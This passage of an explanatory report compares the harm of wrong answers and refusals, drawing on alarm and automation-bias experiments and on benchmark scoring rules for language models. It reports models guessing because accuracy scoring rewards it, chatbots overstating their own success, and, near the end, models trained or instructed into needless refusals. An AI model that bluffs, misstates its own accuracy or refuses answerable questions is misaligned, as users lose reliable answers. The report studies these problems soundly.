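The researchers offer three explanations for the effect on reliance. Frequent alarms may distract people. People may notice false alarms more easily than misses, and so come to see the whole system as unreliable. Or they may look at the gauge in advance to be ready to judge the next alarm.

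Looking ahead would have made sense in this experiment, because the false-alarm aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials. If people did look ahead, they tracked poorly because they were preparing for an alarm, not because they distrusted the silence. Dixon and colleagues object that people with this aid took longer to decide than the other groups, although they accept that people may have spent some of that time double-checking.

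Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, tested whether the effect would disappear if both errors were equally easy to notice. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before every image, the aid showed either a red cue, indicating that the digit was present, or a green cue, indicating that it was absent. After every image, participants learned whether they had been right.

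In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. The researchers measured reliance on green cues by how much less willing people were to report the digit after a green cue than with no cue. Of these two groups, only the one with the more accurate red cues showed this reliance. In the other two groups, less accurate green cues did not significantly change how people responded to red cues, but with about 15 people per group, this is weak evidence of no effect.

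A difference in visibility therefore can't fully explain why false alarms reduce reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them check when it reports that all is well.

Wiczorek and Meyer's later experiment gives some support to this idea. It used a similar task, but 72 students could accept a small penalty to see an image again before deciding. Some read that they were screening for cancer, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. With an aid prone to false alarms, people in the cancer version often looked again after both kinds of cue, while people in the tissue version rarely did. With an aid whose two cues were equally accurate, people checked more often after a cue that no target was present than after a cue that one was. However, statistical tests did not confirm that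 false alarms and misses had different effects on checking after the two kinds of cue.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 people flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was right 90% or 60% of the time. As the theory predicts, more false alarms reduced compliance but not reliance, and more misses reduced reliance but not compliance. False alarms reduced compliance in all of these experiments, but reduced reliance in only some of them.

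### Error type and trust

Two more recent experiments suggest that the type of error affects people's behaviour more than their trust. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with an aid prone to either false alarms or misses. The researchers made the two errors equally noticeable. Trust fell by similar amounts with both unreliable aids, but people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms.

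This pattern fits Meyer's theory but does not contradict the gauge experiment, where students also accepted more of the correct silences from the aid with false alarms (92%) than from the aid with misses (82%). If misses reduce reliance a lot and false alarms reduce it a little, people will still rely more on the aid with false alarms than on the aid with misses. To find out whether false alarms reduce reliance at all, researchers have to compare the aid with one that gives fewer false alarms.

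Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, found that average trust in an automated aid did not differ significantly between a setting with more false alarms and one with more misses. Seventy people used the aid, which was right 83% of the time, to look for mines in sonar images. It made 6 false alarms and 11 misses per 100 images on one setting, and 12 false alarms and 5 misses on the other. Average trust was higher among people the researchers had told about the false alarm rate.

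That was a weak test, because the settings differed by only six errors of each type. The participants were also beginners who got no feedback while using the aid, so they may not have noticed many of its mistakes. The drone experiment is better evidence, because it made both types of error equally noticeable and still found a similar loss of trust.

These results are another reason not to infer behaviour from trust ratings, since users can lose the same amount of trust in two systems but make quite different mistakes with each. Chancey and Handley found that trust helped explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but not why misses reduced reliance. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens also warns against measuring trust instead of behaviour, because the two are often weakly correlated.

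### Why a missed alarm is not a refusal

An alarm gives information even when it is silent, because silence means that nothing is wrong. If a smoke detector stays silent during a fire, that silence is a wrong answer, and a person who goes on sleeping has acted on it. To abstain, the detector would need a third signal, such as a light showing that its sensor had stopped working.

The gauge and drone experiments therefore compared two kinds of wrong answer. Neither aid ever refused to answer, so the experiments can't show whether a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. When the email assistant that highlighted meeting requests missed one, the miss was also more like a wrong answer than a refusal, because a user could take an unmarked email to contain no request.

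A chatbot that says it doesn't know prompts the user to look elsewhere, whereas a smoke detector that misses a fire gives its owner no reason to look for one. Treating refusals as missed alarms would therefore overstate the risk that the user won't realise anything is missing.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) made a comparison much closer to the choice between answering and refusing. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system. Two groups had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials, then without warning stopped advising one group and gave the other wrong advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

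While the advice was correct, it made diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced people's workload. Wrong advice and missing advice each undid some of this benefit. People whose advice disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias, which here means following advice without checking the data behind it. They attribute the smaller effect of missing advice to complacency, meaning that people had stopped monitoring the system closely because the aid had worked so well. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)* reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

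The difference makes sense because people could see when advice was missing and had to make their own diagnosis, while wrong advice looked like the correct advice they had received before. Wickens and colleagues note that earlier research on alerts had found false alarms more harmful than misses, which is consistent with this result. But the reasons may differ. Frequent false alarms do harm partly because people stop believing the alarm, whereas the first piece of wrong advice does harm because people still believe the advice they are given.

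Studies of doctors have also found that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions (2020)* cites one in which doctors read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Correct advice made them more accurate, but incorrect advice made them far less accurate than they were on their own.

The harm from wrong advice, compared with no advice, depends on how well people do without help. Two experiments show how much this harm can vary, because each included a group without AI. One is the experiment with medical questions, from which theRELEVANT comparison takes the group that saw answers without hedges. The other is Shaw and Nave's first experiment with reasoning problems such as the bat and the ball. Here the cost of a false rejection is the accuracy that a right answer would have added, and the cost of a false acceptance is the accuracy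 that a wrong answer takes away. The cost ratio and the threshold follow from these costs as before.

| Questions | Accuracy added by a right answer (points) | Accuracy lost to a wrong answer (points) | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 12 | 32 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Reasoning problems | 25 | 14 | 0.56 | 36% |

For the medical questions, the AI should have shown an answer only if it had at least a 73% chance of being right. Its right answers added little because people could search the internet, and they got about 83% of the questions it answered correctly right without its help. People did much worse on the reasoning problems on their own, so right answers from the AI helped more than wrong ones hurt, and showing an answer with a 40% chance of being right would have raised accuracy on average.

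These thresholds weight every mistake equally. They also don't account for trust, or for users who would take a low-confidence answer more seriously than it deserves. The groups without AI had never had its help, whereas the people in the process control experiment suddenly lost advice they were used to. If complacency makes people worse at working alone, withholding a right answer does more harm than these figures suggest, and both thresholds should be lower.

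### What applies to question answering

The alarm experiments apply most directly to AI tools that monitor something and report problems, such as a program that reviews code for bugs. Programmers may stop investigating its warnings if it flags too many harmless lines, and they have to read the unflagged code if it misses bugs. A developer can use the evidence on compliance and reliance to predict which of these will happen, though it is unclear whether false alarms also make programmers read more of the unflagged code.

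A chatbot's hedges about its own answers work in much the same way. A hedge on a right answer is like a false alarm, and a wrong answer without a hedge is like a miss. In the experiment that randomly added first-person hedges to medical answers, people also became more careful with answers that had no hedge. Needless hedges may have made people less willing to accept unhedged answers, just as false alarms made people less willing to trust the gauge aid when it was silent.

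Other findings are harder to apply to chatbots. The students in Dixon's experiment had a second task that suffered whenever an alarm drew their attention away, but a chatbot usually answers because someone has asked it a question. The students could also check each alarm against the gauge within seconds, and they found out at the end of every trial whether they were right. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical or farming advice often has no quick way to check the answer or learn how it turned out.

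A chatbot also does more of the user's work than an alarm does. An alarm points to a possible problem, whereas a chatbot may diagnose it and recommend what to do. Wickens argues that the more of a task automation takes over, the more it helps when it works and the worse people cope when it fails. By this reasoning, Wu's complete spraying plan was riskier than an alert that his field had weeds, because it left him fewer decisions to make and so fewer chances to catch the mistake.

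Wickens and the paper on the 2015 experiment both recommend that automation show how confident it is, instead of presenting uncertain advice like any other advice. Wickens counts 15 studies of transparency, which includes stating confidence, explaining a recommendation and showing the data behind it. Transparency reduced the harm from automation failures in 12 of them and increased it in none. The studies of AI explanations are less encouraging, because explanations often persuaded people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. A chatbot's explanation may only repeat the mistake, without the raw data that lets an operator check an aid's advice.

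Averages can also hide large differences between users. Schuler and Yang gave 41 people an aid for spotting threats in photographs. Its alarms were right 70% of the time, and participants received feedback after each of 100 trials. On average, they followed 29% of the alarms without checking in the first quarter of the session and 54% in the last. But few people were near that average by the end. About 15 followed more than 90% of the alarms without checking, and about as many followed fewer than 10% without checking. If chatbot users divide in the same way, a single threshold for withholding answers will suit neither group well. Users who accept everything need the system to withhold more wrong answers, while those who check everything can use answers that are less certain.

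The process control experiment is the most relevant evidence for the claim that a wrong answer does more immediate harm than a missing one. It tested only the first failure of an aid that had been perfect until then, and it measured speed, accuracy and workload. A chatbot that refuses one question in five differs because its users would learn to expect refusals and might stop asking.

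## Scoring systems that may decline to answer

In the process control experiment, wrong advice did more damage than missing advice, but most tests of AI systems give a wrong answer and a refusal the same score. They report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so both count as zero. Developers use these tests to compare models and sometimes to train them, so the scoring can affect how often a chatbot declines to answer when it is uncertain.

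### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models are in the same position as a student taking an exam with no penalty for mistakes, who should never leave a question blank. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under accuracy scoring it earns more on average than "I don't know", which always earns zero.

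The errors begin earlier, when a model learns from a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to invent at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but accuracy scores discourage that. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same for four other tests and notes that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests. With four options, a random pick earns a quarter of a point on average.

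This is mainly an argument about incentives, but it has some experimental support. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, found that models rewarded only for right answers stopped abstaining altogether.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the system's accuracy is 80% with no threshold, 76% with the low threshold and 57% with the high one. A threshold can only withhold answers, so it cannot raise accuracy. Anyone who judges a system by accuracy alone assumes that a wrong answer leaves users no worse off than a refusal.

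### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average score for giving it is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold *t*. A model that estimates *p* accurately therefore scores best by answering when *p* is above *t* and abstaining when it is below.

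| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Average score if *p* = 60% | If *p* = 80% | If *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

The penalty is the cost ratio from the earlier threshold calculation, expressed in points. In the example of 100 questions, a penalty of 1 therefore favours the low threshold, and a penalty of 3 favours the high one.

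Some exams already penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, as these exams state their penalties. A single model could then be best under every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. If the threshold is hidden, neither a cautious model nor a bold one can be best under every penalty, because the right level of caution depends on the penalty. Researchers could test whether a model adjusts by comparing its error rates at different thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage.

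The rule still treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. A spraying plan that names a herbicide fatal to the crop would lose no more points than one that gets the best hour for spraying slightly wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too coarse and leaves out hedges and partial answers.

### F-scores

An F-score combines precision and recall into one number:

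F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The weight β sets how much recall matters. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as a weighted average of reciprocals:

1/F = *w*/precision + (1 − *w*)/recall, where *w* = 1/(1 + β²)

With β = 1, precision and recall each have a weight of 0.5. With β = 0.5, which gives the F0.5 score, precision has a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and recall 0.2.

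In the surveys of everyday software, the highest estimated weight for precision, α, was 0.53, for the intruder alarm that calls the police. F0.5 gives precision a weight of 0.8. The two weights belong to different kinds of average, but they can be compared when precision and recall are equal, because each then determines how much a small change in precision changes the score. F0.5 therefore favours precision much more strongly than the people surveyed did. It could still suit a chatbot that gives medical advice, which the surveys did not cover.

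In the 100-question example, the low threshold gives the highest F1 (0.894, compared with 0.889 for no threshold and 0.814 for the high one), while the high threshold gives the highest F0.5 (0.89, compared with 0.86 for the low one and 0.83 for none).

The F0.5 score gives precision a weight of 0.8, but its penalty for a wrong answer relative to a needless refusal depends on the system's score and is not fixed at four to one. Showing one more answer raises an F-score only if the answer's chance of being right is above F/(1 + β²), where F is the current score. For a system with an F0.5 of 0.89, that threshold is about 71%, which treats a wrong answer as about 2.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. For a system with an F0.5 of 0.50, the threshold is 40% and the ratio is only 0.67. The weaker system can therefore improve its score with answers that are more likely wrong than right, even though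 a wrong answer does users the same harm whichever system it comes from.

### Risk–coverage curves

A designer who does not yet know the cost ratio can plot risk against coverage for every threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or 100% minus precision. The example system has a risk of 20% at full coverage, 16% at 90% coverage and 5% at 60% coverage. Risk would stay at about 20% at every level of coverage if the confidence scores were uninformative, and it would be zero up to 80% coverage if they separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

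If one system's curve is below another's at every level of coverage, that system is the better choice for any cost ratio. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the ratio. Researchers sometimes summarize the curve by the area under it, but this gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels nobody would use.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can't reveal overconfidence.

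### The blind spot in calibration error

Expected calibration error is a common measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so overconfidence and underconfidence count the same. Suppose two systems are each right on 70 of 100 questions, but one always states 90% confidence and the other always states 50%. Both have a calibration error of 20 points. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, so the overconfident system shows every answer and scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the underconfident one shows none and scores zero. With a penalty of 1.5, the threshold is 60%, and the overconfident system scores 70 − 45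 = 25 while the underconfident one still scores zero. Which system serves users better depends on the penalty, which the calibration error doesn't include.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, uses a version of calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which also hides whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from May 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 51%. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate (44%) but had a lower calibration error (38%). The direction of the error is clear only for weak models, which are right too rarely to be very underconfident. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, had an accuracy of 4% and a calibration error of 80%, so its error must be mostly overconfidence.

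Subtracting the number of right answers from the number expected shows whether the error was overconfidence or underconfidence. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which Trent Cash and colleagues did this for people and four chatbots. In one task, the chatbots had to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. Gemini predicted it would get 10.03 right on average and got 0.93. Afterwards it estimated that it had got 14.40 right, so its overconfidence grew from about 9 sketches to more than 13. People also started out overconfident, but lowered their estimates after the task. The researchers collected their data over two years from models that are now old, and Gemini's result was extreme. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did.

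### Current rates of error and abstention

AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures whether models decline questions they can't answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, defines the score as:

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Refusals and partly right answers score zero, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. The questions cover business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one question, which describe admitting ignorance as better than giving a wrong answer but don't specify how much better.

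At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on the current version, 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored 46. The shares of wrong answers and refusals in the table are calculated from the published figures, and the last two columns show what the same answers would score with heavier penalties.

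| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 37% | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 times the penalty for a needless refusal. The comparison at heavier penalties for wrong answers is a little unfair to it, however, because it might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated those penalties.

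These results are much better than the test's first ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13. The current version leaves out questions that most models could answer, so the questions have not become easier since then.

A model that gets more questions right can also get more wrong. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same as its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. The published rates imply that the newer model got about 1.8 more questions in every 100 right and about 1.8 more wrong, which cancel out when each wrong answer loses one point. If each wrong answer lost three points, the older model would have been 3.6 points ahead.

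Hallucination rates, another common measure, need care because companies define them differently. Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to get right, so right answers don't count toward the rate. Claude Fable 5.1's figures give a rate of 69% (22/32), although only about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on this measure. OpenAI gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% within about three hours (Fortune, 2026). The 51% and the 2% can't be compared without knowing which questions and which denominator OpenAI used.

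The denominator also creates an odd incentive in the company's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 replaced one refusal in every 100 questions with a right answer. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% (22/32) to 71% (22/31), because the denominator would include one fewer refusal. After weighting, the two changes almost cancel, so the model would get no credit for an answer that helps users.

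### Being right every time

All of these scores count one attempt per question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

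Kelly and colleagues built the groups around questions that at least one model had got wrong, so models should make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions. Still, a user who gets one right answer can't assume that the model will answer the next similar question correctly.

The inconsistency could also help a system decide when to abstain. The five best models solved every group at least some of the time, which suggests that many of their errors were lapses rather than fixed gaps in ability. A system could answer a question several times and decline if its answers disagreed. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that detects invented facts in a similar way. The method misses errors that a model repeats every time, and it takes more computation.

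### Penalties and needless refusals

The main objection to heavy penalties is that they can reward refusing too much. A system that declined every question would score zero on AA-Omniscience, which would have matched or beaten 36 of the 40 models in the first results. Refusing is an even easier way to improve the hallucination rate. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%, well below those of far more capable models.

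Training can produce the same problem. *KARL* reports that several existing methods made models abstain more but also made them considerably less accurate. In one setup, the model soon abstained on every question. A simple instruction can also cause needless refusals. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked evidence eliminated its invented answers in a 50-question test, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

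In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. The paper says that abstaining this often severely limits a model's usefulness. But it doesn't show how many of the withheld answers would have been right, so some refusals may have served users well. Abstaining also need not reduce the number of right answers. Two smaller models in the same test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions, but Llama declined 31% and answered 30% wrongly, while Gemma declined about 3% and answered 59% wrongly.

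Better training can also avoid much of the loss. *KARL* proposes a method that improved accuracy about as fast as training that ignored abstention, while the model still abstained much more often. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy. A penalty does the most harm when a model can't distinguish its doubtful answers from the rest.

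### Where the penalties come from

Neither *AA-Omniscience* nor Kalai and colleagues base their penalties on measured harm to users. *AA-Omniscience* sets the penalty at 1 to match the reward for a right answer. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept arbitrary or even random thresholds, as long as the instructions state them.

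That is reasonable for testing whether a model can adjust to a threshold, but it doesn't show which threshold a designer should use. The two experiments that included a group without AI gave cost ratios of 2.7 for the medical questions and 0.56 for the reasoning problems. Judging by those ratios, a penalty of 1 would be too low for the medical questions and too high for the reasoning problems.

The designers of RoomLine, a telephone system for booking rooms, estimated thresholds from how each kind of error affected callers' success. Researchers could set a benchmark's penalty similarly by giving some people the right answer to each question, some a wrong answer and some a refusal, and comparing how well each group does.
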